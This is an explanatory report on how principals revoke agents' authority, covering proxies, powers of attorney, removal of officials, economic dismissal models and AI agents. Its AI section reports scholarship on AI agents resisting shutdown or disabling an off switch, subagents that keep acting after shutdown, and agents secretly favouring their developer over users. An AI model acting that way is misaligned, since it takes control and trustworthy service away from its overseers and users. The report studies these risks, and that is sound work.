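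Enforcing the proxy can also be defended. Ronald agreed to it when he bought the shares. Herbert was giving up control of a company he had run for 33 years and accepting a promise to pay for most of the price. Without the votes, he could not have stopped a new board from dismissing him or approving a merger that made his security worth less. A founder without that protection might refuse to sell. If the buyer pays less for shares without votes, the founder also pays for part of his own protection. As Allen observed, there is nothing suspect about using a contractual right in one's own interest.

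The weakness of this case is that members of the public also had money in Dart. They held its Class A shares, which carried no votes, and had no say in the bargain between father and son. They could never outvote Herbert, but while he owned the voting shares, he at least lost money on them if he ran the company badly. A chief executive who fears dismissal can ask for generous severance pay instead of a proxy, so that the company can still remove him if it pays. If a founder insists on votes, a proxy that expires after a few years would do less harm than one for life.

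Making a manager's proxy irrevocable for as long as he holds office is also circular, because his votes help to keep him in office and his office keeps the proxy irrevocable. But if the board dismissed a chief executive whose job was his only interest in the company, his proxy would presumably become revocable. Herbert found that his votes did not give him secure day-to-day control. In September 1994 Dart's board formed a committee of four directors from outside the family to handle matters on which he and Ronald disagreed, and the committee was soon said to have taken over all of the company's affairs. Allen called the vote substantial but not "surefire" protection for Herbert.

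California is stricter than Delaware. Its statute lists the specific interests that can make a proxy irrevocable, as the Delaware Court of Chancery noted in *Hawkins v. Daniel* (2022).

### Selling the shares

A proxy that its maker cannot revoke may still end when he sells the shares. That was the issue in *Hawkins v. Daniel*, a dispute over control of Danco Laboratories, the company licensed to sell the abortion drug mifepristone in the United States. Danco's founder, Joseph Pike, controlled it through 100 shares in a management company. In 1996 the Population Council, which had licensed the drug to Danco, learned that Pike had pleaded guilty to forgery and insisted that he give up control. Pike agreed to sell 75 of the shares, but the sale would take time. So in February 1997 he gave three investors, including Bradley Daniel, an irrevocable proxy over all 100. The investors no longer trusted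 Pike to manage the company, and the irrevocable proxy helped them remove him from control at once.

The proxy was meant to last only until the investors could set up an ordinary board, but it was still in force more than twenty years later. By then a partnership owned the 75 shares and was winding up. Sharon Hawkins, who held 88 per cent of the partnership, wanted to buy the shares free of the proxy. Daniel argued that the proxy bound every later owner.

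Vice Chancellor Laster ruled for Hawkins. A seller's proxy normally ends with the sale, even if it is irrevocable, because the seller no longer has any votes to delegate. An owner can create a proxy that also binds later buyers who know of it, but only in plain and unambiguous language. If the language is unclear, Delaware judges interpret it in favour of the shares' owner and do not consider outside evidence of what the parties meant. Pike's proxy defined the stockholder simply as Pike. When the first buyer acquired the 75 shares, the parties drafted an addendum to bind that buyer, which would have been unnecessary if the proxy already bound all buyers.

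The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in *Daniel v. Hawkins* (2023). Justice Valihura explained that shareholder voting is a good way to make decisions only if the voters bear the financial consequences, and that an irrevocable proxy held by someone who does not bear them permanently breaks that link. Under the ruling, an owner who cannot revoke a proxy can often escape it by selling the shares. That is a poor remedy for an owner who wants to keep them, and a well-advised lender or founder can now prevent the escape by including a clear sentence that binds later owners.

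### Durable powers of attorney

A durable power of attorney is a written grant of authority that continues after the principal loses capacity. The American Law Institute also allows for authority, usually called a springing power, that begins only when the principal loses capacity.

Suppose the mill owner signs a durable power of attorney in favour of her son. Unlike the neighbour with a power over her lorry, he is her agent and owes her loyalty, and she can revoke his authority at any time while she is well. If she develops dementia, his authority stays the same, but she can no longer revoke it. If he then sold the lorry to himself for half its value, he would breach his duty, because the sale requires her informed consent and she can no longer give it. She may not notice the sale, and the duty protects her only if somebody else finds out and acts.

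This also makes abuse hard to count. The victim may be unable to follow her own accounts, the suspect often keeps them, and relatives may disagree in good faith about whether a payment was a gift she would have wanted to make. So complaints and court cases probably understate the problem, and it is hard to know by how much.

Any safeguard has to bring in another person or take effect while she is still well. She can require her son to send regular accounts to her daughter, forbid him to make gifts to himself, or appoint both children and let neither sell property alone. If local law allows it, she can also name someone who may remove him, in case she loses the power to do so herself. These arrangements have drawbacks. For example, two children who must agree may quarrel while the bills go unpaid.

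A springing power gives the son no authority while his mother is well, which seems safer, but somebody then has to decide when she has lost capacity, and she never sees how he handles her money while she can still dismiss him. If she has a relative who will check the accounts, she would probably do better to let her son start early and watch his work for a few years.

### Officials removable only for cause

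Legislatures sometimes restrict a principal's power to dismiss so that the principal does not have full control. The US Congress allowed the president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this restriction in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. Congress later created many other agencies on the assumption that they would have some independence from the White House (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Officials can gain similar protection by contract, as Robert Moses did in New York through promises to bondholders.

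President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He wrote that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. His letters did not accuse them of any of the three faults, according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. Both sued, but Bedoya later withdrew to look for other work.

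On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that the Court held the restriction on removal unconstitutional and expressly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise presidential power. In a passage quoted by the Texas Standard, Roberts wrote that these officials are accountable to the president, and the president to the people, only if the president can remove them.

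The two sides disagree about who the principal is. If commissioners work for the president, a law that stops him from dismissing them leaves him responsible for people he cannot control. If they work for the public under laws Congress passed, the president is more like a manager, who might dismiss an inspector for investigating his friends. Roberts has a point that voters cannot dismiss a commissioner themselves, so protecting her from the president does not make her answerable to them. But a president who can dismiss her for any reason can dismiss her for enforcing the law, and voters may never learn why he did it.

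The Court did not extend its ruling to every office. Roberts accepted that some offices, such as the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, do not carry executive power. On the same day, the Court ruled on Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss for cause. A lower court had already ordered that she keep her position during her lawsuit, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court let her stay until the lower courts resolve the case. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes this as a narrow ruling that the administration had failed to let her argue her case.

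## Legal scholarship on revoking the authority of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that can plan a task and carry it out with little supervision. It is usually built on a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text) and uses other software to do things such as search the web, send emails or pay for goods.

An AI agent is not an agent in law. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) points out that the *Restatement* allows only a "person" to be an agent. Companies and governments count as persons because they can hold rights and owe duties, but software cannot. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) adds that the definition of agency requires the agent to consent to act for someone else, which software cannot do. It describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could have a discount.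 The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this.

If the mill owner replaces her manager with an AI agent, she has delegated the work in the economist's sense. But the program is not her agent in law, so it has no legal authority for her to revoke, though she can still try to stop it.

### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

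Kolt sorts the ways of controlling an agent into three groups. Incentives apply mainly before the agent starts work, monitoring applies during the work, and enforcement comes afterwards. He doubts that any of them will transfer easily to AI.

A share of the profits gives a human manager a reason to buy grain cheaply, but a program has no use for money. If engineers built one that pursued its own wealth, they would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to control. Kolt also thinks that incentives often address the wrong problem. They can discourage disloyalty in a human agent, but an AI agent often fails because its task is unlike anything in its training data, which a bonus would not fix.

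Monitoring an AI agent is difficult because it can work faster, and on a larger scale, than a person can follow. A second AI system could watch the first but may have the same faults. Even good monitoring only identifies a problem, and somebody must then act on it.

The enforcement methods Kolt lists are termination of the relationship, legal penalties such as fines, and informal sanctions such as a damaged reputation. He argues that penalties and informal sanctions have little effect on a program that does not value money, freedom or its reputation. He also argues that a principal may find it too costly to terminate an AI agent if a great deal depends on its work, and that some AI agents may be able to resist a shutdown.

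He supports the second objection with theoretical work, including a model of a machine that can disable its own off switch. He says there is limited but growing evidence that current AI agents pursue interests of their own. He does not estimate how often either obstacle arises. He also warns against making an AI agent value its freedom so that the threat of losing it would improve its conduct, because the agent would then have a reason to resist being switched off.

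### Stopping a program that has no fear of dismissal

Several scholars conclude that agency law cannot discipline AI because a machine has nothing to lose. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous draft submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, gives the example of a seller who tells an estate agent to hide a crack in a house. A human agent may refuse for fear of losing her licence or being sued by the buyers. An AI agent without safeguards would leave the crack out of the description. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, likewise observe that fines and prison discipline human agents but not software.

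This is a good reason not to rely on the threat of dismissal, but it does not show that dismissal itself fails to stop the program. If the mill owner withdraws the program's access to her bank account, it can no longer pay from that account, whether or not the threat would have deterred it. Kolt somewhat obscures the difference between deterring an agent and stopping one by describing all three forms of enforcement as primarily punitive.

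A program that is indifferent to being stopped may even be easier to dismiss than a human manager, who might hide the order book for fear of losing the job. But a program that is indifferent to money may still have a reason to keep running, whatever its goal, because it usually cannot finish a task once somebody has switched it off. Kolt notes that some researchers expect this tendency to arise even if nobody designs it.

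Stopping an AI system does not work if the principal cannot find it, cannot shut it down, or cannot do without it. For example, a mill whose staff no longer know how to buy grain without its program may have to leave the program running even when it makes bad purchases.

An owner may also stop a program too late. Suppose a fault makes the program order a tonne of wheat every second, and the owner notices after ten minutes. She can prevent further orders, but she still has to deal with the 600 tonnes already ordered.

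The threat of dismissal may still lead the company that sells the program to make it safer, since the company does care about money. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that a company facing liability might instead discard its records or divide the system among separate businesses, so that nobody can tell who was at fault. Even an honest company may fail to correct the program, because researchers do not yet understand much of what language models do.

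### Several parties with a hand on the switch

A human agent usually knows whose instructions to follow. With an AI agent, one company may train the model, another may host it and set its standing instructions, and a third may add its own tools and instructions before the user types a request. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that the developers' instructions override the user's for safety and security, so the program cannot give the user undivided loyalty.

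Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls the developers of AI agents "shadow principals" because they keep a lasting, largely hidden influence over a program that supposedly acts for the user. Their influence is extensive but incomplete. She argues that current agency law cannot deal with them adequately, and proposes adapting it rather than abandoning it.

Suppose the mill owner subscribes to a grain-buying service from a software firm, and the firm rents its language model from a larger AI company. She can cancel her subscription and withdraw access to her bank account, which stops the program from spending her money but not the money of the firm's other customers. The firm can close the service for everyone. The AI company can stop every service the firm runs on the model by cutting off the firm's access, but it may never have heard of the mill and cannot cancel the owner's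 contract with a farmer. If the firm instead ran a downloaded copy of the model on its own computers, the AI company might be unable to stop it.

Either company can withdraw the owner's grain buyer, so she may lose it without having dismissed it. She may also need the companies' help to stop it completely. Her position is strongest if she controls the accounts through which it spends money and sends messages, since she can then close them without asking anyone.

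*Agents Aren't Agents*, a draft paper, imagines a literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI to offer new authors' manuscripts to publishers. It suggests that LitAI itself is the author's agent and should take full responsibility for what its program does. If that is right, the author can revoke LitAI's authority by giving the company notice in the ordinary way, even if she cannot switch off the program, and LitAI must then stop the program.

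A person who uses an AI tool to update her own blog has no legal agent, so she has no agent's authority to revoke. When a passenger asks an airline's AI agent to book a flight for under $300, the draft treats the passenger as at best an outsider dealing with the airline. The passenger can cancel the request but has no power over the program.

A contract can strengthen or weaken the user's position. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that AI companies can use their terms of service to narrow their duties, and that users rarely have the bargaining power to object. A user who can negotiate should ask the company to promise to stop the program within a fixed time of receiving notice.

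### Subagents and people who have not heard

Agents sometimes appoint subagents to do part of their work. Under the common law, they may generally do this only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal. Kolt doubts that this rule transfers easily to AI, partly because it is hard to say what a program believes. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, could already create other AI agents to help it. Kolt also cites a warning by Alan Chan and colleagues that stopping an AI agent may require intervening on its subagents as well.

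Suppose the mill's grain buyer has started a second program to book lorries and has hired a freelancer online to inspect the wheat. This is plausible, since researchers have already used the language model GPT-4 to recruit a human worker for a test meant to keep out machines. If the owner then shuts down the grain buyer, the second program may keep booking lorries for wheat that nobody has bought, because it may be running on another computer with its own copy of her card details. The freelancer will keep working until somebody tells him to stop, and will expect to be paid.

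To stop all the subagents, the owner needs to know that they exist. Kolt supports measures that would help, including identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved, and continuous tracking and records of its actions. The owner could also give each subagent access that expires after a day unless she renews it. This would sometimes interrupt useful work, but a forgotten subagent would soon lose the ability to spend her money.

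The farmers may not know that she has shut down the buying program. If the buyer were a human agent, apparent authority could then outlast revocation. Since the program is not an agent in law, a court might instead treat a late order as the owner's own message, sent through a tool. She should warn the farmers in either case.

Software can sometimes warn sellers that a buyer has revoked her agent's authority. If a seller's website checks the buyer's login before each order, the agent's orders fail once she cancels the login. A farmer who takes orders by email may not check anything, so she still has to write to him.

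### Controls that do not depend on the agent

Desai and Riedl agree that AI agents are not agents in law, but they think agency law still gives engineers a useful list of problems to solve. They criticise Kolt for judging AI by the common law's methods of controlling people, even though he accepts that AI agents work very differently than people do. They also think he neglects outsiders. They describe termination as a powerful part of managing an agent, but one that works only after misconduct, so they put more weight on limits set in advance.

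Many of these limits come from application programming interfaces (APIs), fixed formats through which one program requests something from another. In one of their examples, a historian called Marla asks an AI agent to find works on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book for $24 million. The seller's software requests the money from her card company, but the purchase fails because the price exceeds her credit limit.

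The card company can refuse to pay without persuading the AI agent of anything, much as a bank can refuse a cheque signed by a manager the mill has dismissed. Marla can also ask for an alert whenever a purchase exceeds $250, and can dispute a payment afterwards.

Sellers can also cut off an AI agent by refusing its requests. Desai and Riedl expect them to do this if an agent causes too many returns or disputed payments, which gives the company behind the agent a reason to reduce its errors. Courts may help sellers keep agents off their sites. In March 2026, a US court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an AI company whose shopping agent had been using Amazon's site without identifying itself as an AI agent.

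This answer is convincing for the $24 million book but less so for a $3,000 book within Marla's credit limit, because the card company has no reason to refuse that purchase. The controls also work only if the AI agent has to pass through them. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, can get around some of the barriers because it can enter any command a person could. Spending limits also do not help a business that cannot operate without its AI agent, such as the mill, because the card company can block a purchase but cannot run the business.

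In their earlier paper, Riedl and Desai consider an AI agent that is loyal to the wrong party. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user never sees the cheaper offer, so never learns of a reason to dismiss the agent. Riedl and Desai propose that developers train AI agents to be loyal to users and to tell outsiders whom they represent. Such training would help, but the company that profits from the deal may also train the agent, so an outside check would still be necessary.

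### The European Union's stop requirement

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene in their operation or interrupt them. The provider must include a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment and credit scoring, and some that are part of regulated products such as machinery.

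The requirement was due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

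Article 14 directly addresses the danger that nobody has the means to stop a system. Halting in a safe state also matters, because an abrupt halt can cause harm, for example by leaving a machine halfway through a movement. But a stop button is useful only if the person who can press it notices a reason to do so. Kolt doubts that human oversight is enough on its own, since people often use AI for work that it does faster or better than they can. An employer that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work may also hesitate to press the button.

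The mill's grain buyer would probably not count as high-risk, so the owner could not rely on Article 14 and would have to get a way to stop it through her contract.

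## Economic models of dismissal as a threat

Economists have used formal models to study how much an agent must stand to lose before the threat of dismissal influences him, and when a principal would carry out the threat. They state their assumptions, then work out what people would do if everyone pursued their own interests.

### An agent with something to lose

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered officials who might take bribes. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out their model for students. An inspector earns a wage w and could earn v in another job. If he takes a bribe, his employer detects it with probability p, and he has to take the other job. Otherwise he keeps both his wage and the bribe. He therefore stays honest if

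p(w − v) ≥ (1 − p) × bribe.

Suppose someone offers an employee a £5,000 bribe and the employer detects one bribe in five. He can expect to gain £4,000 by accepting, since he keeps the money four times out of five. To outweigh that, his job must pay at least £20,000 more than the one he would take if dismissed. If both jobs paid the same, dismissal would cost him nothing and any bribe would tempt him.

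High wages are an expensive way to keep officials honest. According to *Becker Stigler (1974)* (2016), a set of study notes on Becker and Stigler's paper, the government can recover the cost by charging officials an entrance fee when they take the job. A pension can also give an agent something to lose. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies similar reasoning to police officers. Even an officer about to retire may behave well to avoid forfeiting his pension.

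### The no-shirking condition

Most agents who disappoint their principals take no bribes and simply do less than they should. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, worked out how much an employer must pay to prevent this. In their model a worker either works properly or shirks, and the employer dismisses any shirker it catches. They use these quantities:

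- w is the yearly wage.
- e is the cost to the worker of working properly, expressed in money.
- q is the yearly rate at which the employer catches a shirker. If q is 0.5, a shirker lasts two years on average.
- b is the yearly rate at which workers leave for unrelated reasons, such as moving house.
- r is the rate at which the worker discounts the future, like an interest rate.
- V is the present value of everything a worker without a job can expect, including benefits and pay from later jobs.

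The product rV is the steady yearly income worth as much to the worker as V. For example, if V is £200,000 and r is 0.05, rV is £10,000 a year.

Let J be the value of having the job, so that a worker who loses it is worse off by J − V. The yearly return on having the job equals the wage, minus the cost of effort, minus the expected loss from leaving. For an honest worker this gives

rJ = w − e − b(J − V).

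A shirker saves the effort but loses the job more often:

rJ = w − (b + q)(J − V).

At the lowest wage that prevents shirking, the job is worth the same either way. Subtracting one equation from the other then gives J − V = e/q, which is the least a worker must stand to lose by dismissal if he is to work properly. Putting this into the second equation gives the no-shirking condition:

w ≥ rV + (r + b + q)e/q.

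Suppose the mill's manager finds the effort of careful work as bad as losing £10,000 a year, so that e is 10 in thousands of pounds, and that r is 0.05 and b is 0.1. If the owner checks the books fairly often and q is 0.5, she must pay him 0.65 × 10 ÷ 0.5, or £13,000 a year more than rV. If she rarely checks and q is 0.1, she must pay 0.25 × 10 ÷ 0.1, or £25,000 more. In both cases £10,000 compensates him for the effort, and the rest, £3,000 or £15,000, makes him fear losing the job. Better bookkeeping that raised q from 0.1 to 0.5 would therefore save her £12,000 a year in wages, and would be worth buying if it cost less than that.

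The condition also explains why an agent who expects to leave anyway is expensive to discipline. If the manager expects to leave in about six months whatever he does, b is 2, and even with q at 0.5 the required premium over rV is £51,000 a year. Most owners would not pay that, so they have to watch such a manager more closely or limit what he can do.

### When other jobs are easy to find

An agent with good prospects elsewhere has a high V and needs higher pay. Shapiro and Stiglitz extend the condition to a whole labour market, in which V depends on how long a dismissed worker stays unemployed. If u is the unemployment rate and every firm pays the same wage, that wage must be at least

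unemployment benefit + e + (e/q)(b/u + r).

If there is no unemployment benefit, q is 0.5 and the other figures are unchanged, the required wage is £31,000 when 10 per cent of workers are unemployed and £51,000 when 5 per cent are. At full employment no wage is high enough, because a dismissed worker immediately finds an equally good job. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that some unemployment must persist in any market where employers cannot monitor workers perfectly.

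Their result depends on treating all workers as identical, so that dismissal carries no stigma. If owners of other mills hear why the manager left, he may lose far more than a few months' pay. He also loses more if he has to pay to move or has skills that are useful only in his present job. Shapiro and Stiglitz accept that such losses can make workers careful even at full employment. They think unemployment matters most for low-paid manual workers, whose employers look less at their work history.

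The owner could instead ask the manager to deposit a sum that he forfeits if she catches him shirking. He may not have the money. More basically, she would gain by accusing him falsely and keeping the deposit, and a court could not easily tell who was right. Deferred pay creates the same temptation, since she can dismiss him just before the higher pay is due. Akerlof and Katz find that, in various stylised cases without explicit deposits, a firm does better to pay a wage premium than to accept shirking early in the contract.

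MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) show that an agreement enforced by termination works only if both sides expect the employer to keep those who perform well and dismiss those who do not. A reputation for fairness can encourage this belief, but Shapiro and Stiglitz doubt that reputation works especially well, because job applicants often don't know whom a firm has dismissed or whether it had good reason.

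### What dismissal costs the principal

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, an employer can immediately replace a shirker with an identical worker, so it never hesitates to fire one. Most principals first have to consider what they would lose by dismissing an agent.

The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose an agent's work yields 100 a year, some of which he can take for himself. A replacement would yield 95 and take nothing, but switching would cost 20 and the outgoing agent could do 15 of harm. If the principal dismisses him, she ends the year with 95 − 20 − 15 = 60. If she keeps him, she has 100 minus whatever he takes. She should therefore dismiss him only if he takes more than 40, which covers the 5 in lost yield, the 20 for switching and the 15 of harm.

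An agent who knows these figures can take 39 and keep his job, even if the principal finds out. If she also suspects that any replacement would take 10, he can take up to 50.

The length of the relationship matters too. The figure of 40 is based on a single year, but the principal pays for the switch and suffers the harm only once. Over five years, ignoring discounting, she would lose 25 on the weaker replacement and 35 in one-off costs, a total of 60, so she should dismiss an agent who takes more than 12 a year. A board that worries mainly about this year's accounts will tolerate more than three times as much.

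### Managers who invest in themselves with the owner's money

The agent can often raise the cost of his own dismissal. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes managers who invest their company's money in assets that only they can run well. A secretary can do the same by keeping files that nobody else understands, and a plant manager by always having a project under way that only he can finish.

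In their model the manager first makes an investment that the company cannot undo, and then negotiates his pay with the board. The money is already spent by then, so the board compares only what the company would earn under him with what it would earn under the best replacement. The larger his advantage, the more pay he can demand. The board dismisses him only if the company would earn more under a replacement by a certain margin, which is wider for a lenient board.

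In a hypothetical example, a railway's chief executive invests £100 million in new track, which brings in £200 million under him and would bring in £160 million under his best replacement. He then considers spending another £44 million, which would bring in a further £40 million under him or £32 million under the replacement. Shareholders would lose £4 million on the extra track, so he should pay them the £44 million as a dividend instead.

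But the extra track widens the gap between him and the replacement from 40 to 48. If he can negotiate pay equal to half the gap, he earns 4 more, and shareholders lose 8 in all. If he owns 1 per cent of the shares, his part of that loss is only 0.08. He therefore builds the track, and replacing him afterwards costs the company more than before.

Assets that the company can resell, or decisions that a successor can reverse, protect a manager less. Shleifer and Vishny point out that hiring more workers is a poor way for a manager to entrench himself, because the next manager can dismiss them. Personal loyalties protect him better. They cite the film-maker Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left. An executive can encourage such loyalty by relying on informal promises that people trust only because he made them.

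This may also explain why a company's share price can jump when an executive dies suddenly, even though the board was right not to dismiss him. A dismissed executive can take his customers with him, but if he dies, the company probably keeps many of them and no longer pays his salary.

The evidence that managers entrench themselves deliberately is weaker than the argument that they have reason to. Shleifer and Vishny cite studies of wasteful acquisitions and oil exploration, but managers may invest in railways simply because they like running railways. They admit that this explanation would be extremely difficult to reject, because it fits almost anything managers do. The owner depends on the manager to the same degree in either case, and asking him about his motives will not tell her much about how to reduce that dependence.

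Companies can limit the damage with fairly crude rules. A head office can give each division a fixed investment budget, or require projects to return more than the cost of capital, though either rule means losing some good projects. Slower investment also gives the head office time to see how a manager performs before he commits more. Shleifer and Vishny add that a board can promise generous severance pay, which gives the manager less reason to make himself irreplaceable.

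### Dependence that grows after signing

An owner can become dependent on an agent even if the agent did nothing to cause it. She may have ten suppliers to choose from before she signs a contract, but a year later only one knows her machines. The economist Oliver Williamson called the resulting danger "ex post small numbers opportunism", a phrase that *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) takes up.

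In their example, a printer installs a press next to a publisher and charges $5,500 a day to print for it. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and moving it elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000 a day. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is bad and push the price down to just above $3,500 a day, the most that any other publisher nearby would pay. Without that second publisher, the printer would accept anything above $2,500, which covers the running costs and the $1,000 he could earn by moving the press.

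The printer can exploit the publisher as well. If a newspaper publisher has no other press available on a given night, the printer can invent a breakdown and ask for more money. He can also threaten to remove the press. That would break the contract, and a court might forbid it, but even a short interruption could cost the newspaper so much that the threat is believable. A book publisher can plan further ahead and send the work to another city. Klein and colleagues suggest this is one reason newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers don't.

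If the newspaper buys the press, it no longer has to fear that the printer will take it away. But it still needs someone to run the press, and if only one employee knows how to maintain it, the newspaper now depends on her. Klein and colleagues recognise that buying the asset does not help when the knowledge that matters belongs to the employee.

If leaving a supplier would cost the mill owner 20, that supplier can later charge her up to 20 more than a rival would without losing her business. A supplier who anticipates this can afford to bid below cost at the start. An unusually cheap first contract may therefore leave her no better off overall, so she should ask every bidder what it would cost to leave.

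### Making the threat believable

A principal who dismisses one agent at a loss may gain from the effect on the others. Suppose an owner has ten mills, each with its own manager, and one manager takes 25. Dismissing him costs 40, which leaves her 15 worse off than keeping him. If the other nine managers each take 2 less as a result, she gains 18 and should dismiss him. This works only if the others learn why he left, and an owner with a single mill has no other managers to deter.

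The risk of losing repeat business can have a similar effect between firms. Klein and colleagues consider withdrawing future orders a major way of enforcing agreements, because contracts cannot cover everything and lawsuits are expensive. A bank can likewise refuse a borrower's next loan. Stiglitz and Weiss (1983), in *Incentive effects of terminations*, applied the idea to both credit and employment.

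A second supplier directly reduces the cost of dismissal. Suppose the principal in the earlier example gives a small part of the work to another firm, which learns the business, and the switching cost falls from 20 to 5. The incumbent can then take only 25, instead of 40, before she dismisses him. If he would otherwise take the full 40, she gains as long as the arrangement costs her less than 15 a year. But the second firm must be able to do the whole job, so a supplier that has only ever printed the mill's calendars is no threat to the firm that prints its sacks.

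Klein and colleagues treat such spare facilities as wasteful, because the publisher would not buy them if it could trust the printer. That is true of their example, but a spare press is also useful when the first breaks down, so part of its cost is ordinary insurance.

The principal can also adopt a rule in advance, such as a contract that expires after three years unless she renews it. By itself this may change little, because she still loses 40 by letting the agent go at expiry, so she renews. The rule is more believable if someone who does not bear the dismissal cost applies it, or if breaking it would cost her something, for instance because a lender requires a new tender.

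Banks and Sundaram (1998), in *Optimal Retention in Principal/Agent Models*, examine a principal who cannot commit in advance to how she will act. She employs a series of agents, whose ability and effort she cannot observe, and can influence them only by deciding whom to keep. Under general conditions, she keeps an agent only if his results exceed a certain level, and more able agents choose better actions. The threat of dismissal is credible because she has reason to expect more from a new agent than from one whose results have fallen below that level, so replacing him is in her own interest.

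Banks and Sundaram also find that a retained agent's productivity necessarily declines over time, but that retained agents are still better on average than untried ones because the principal has already removed weaker agents. An owner may therefore be right to keep a trusted manager who has become slightly less productive. But she cannot follow her rule if she has no one else to try.

### When dismissal is too easy

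A principal can also make dismissal too easy. If the mill owner can replace her manager at any time for reasons unrelated to his work, he has less reason to learn her machines or win customers she will keep. Such dismissals raise b in the no-shirking condition. If b rises from 0.1 to 0.4 and q stays at 0.5, the premium over rV rises from £13,000 to £19,000.

Bozzoli and Pommey (2026), in *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard*, model this problem in more detail. An agent chooses whether to work hard on a project, and the principal then privately learns how good her alternatives are. If she cancels the project, nobody finds out whether it would have succeeded, so the agent cannot collect a bonus for success.

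Suppose effort costs the agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 30 to 80 per cent. If the principal always completes the project, a bonus of 20 for success is enough, because effort raises the agent's chance of receiving it by 50 percentage points. If the agent expects her to cancel four times in ten, she must offer about 33. But the larger bonus raises her expected payment on completion from 16 to about 27, so she is more tempted to cancel, which discourages the agent further.

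A cancellation fee can break this circle. It makes cancelling less attractive to the principal, which gives the agent a better chance of earning his bonus, even though he receives the fee however hard he worked. In 2011 the public authority in Nottingham chose a new consortium to run and extend the city's tram system, although the first operator, Arrow, had completed its line successfully. Arrow received compensation for the early end of its contract. A bidder that expects such compensation has more reason to build well than one that could lose everything when plans change.

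Bozzoli and Pommey find that a principal who is free to set the cancellation fee does not choose the one that is best for both sides together. She tends to protect low-value projects too much and valuable ones too little, partly because protecting the agent can mean sharing more of the gains with him. When she chooses a contract with no fee, she always cancels too often. They conclude that a legal minimum fee can help, though not with low-value projects.

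Two other models reach similar conclusions. In *Managerial turnover and entrenchment*, severance pay commits a board to be lenient about replacement, which improves the first manager's effort. *Executive Compensation and the Optimality of Managerial Entrenchment* finds that a manager who is hard to remove can trust a promise of deferred pay. These results support paying agents who leave for reasons outside their control, but not an agent caught stealing, because that would reduce his loss from dismissal and bring back the problem that high wages were meant to solve. However, if an owner has to pay only blameless managers when they leave, he has a reason to find fault with all of them.

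### Mistakes, sudden thefts and quiet departures

Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that an employer never dismisses an honest worker for shirking. If their condition is extended so that the mill owner wrongly dismisses an honest manager at a yearly rate f, dismissal must cost him e/(q − f) instead of e/q. With q at 0.5 and f at 0.1, the required premium over rV rises from £13,000 to £16,250. If she accuses honest and dishonest managers equally often, no wage will deter dishonesty. An owner who responds to thefts by dismissing people on weak suspicion may therefore get more theft.

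These models also assume that a shirker gains a little at a time. A manager who can empty the mill's account in an afternoon already has the money by the time she dismisses him. In the first example, the wage gave him £20,000 to lose, which might deter him from stealing £15,000 but not £200,000, even if she were certain to catch him. Requiring a second signature on large payments would be cheaper than raising his wage enough to deter the larger theft.

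The agents in these models also leave without resisting once the principal dismisses them. The dismissal cost does include 15 for harm, but that is a fixed sum the principal can foresee. A real agent who expects dismissal may act before the principal does.

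## Models of an agent that can resist or pre-empt dismissal

A ruler who gives a general enough soldiers to defend her also gives him enough to overthrow her. If she keeps the army small to prevent a coup, she leaves herself exposed to her enemies. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a count in which coups account for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

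### A general who would inherit the ruler's enemies

McMahon and Slantchev think the usual account of the dilemma overlooks that a general who seizes power still has to deal with the enemy the ruler hired him to fight, and may lose.

In this model, the ruler first chooses a general and decides how many soldiers and weapons to give him. Candidates differ in ability and in how much their social group benefits from her rule. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup, which lowers his payoff by c whether or not it succeeds. Finally, whoever holds power faces an outside threat of size T, such as a foreign army or a rebellion.

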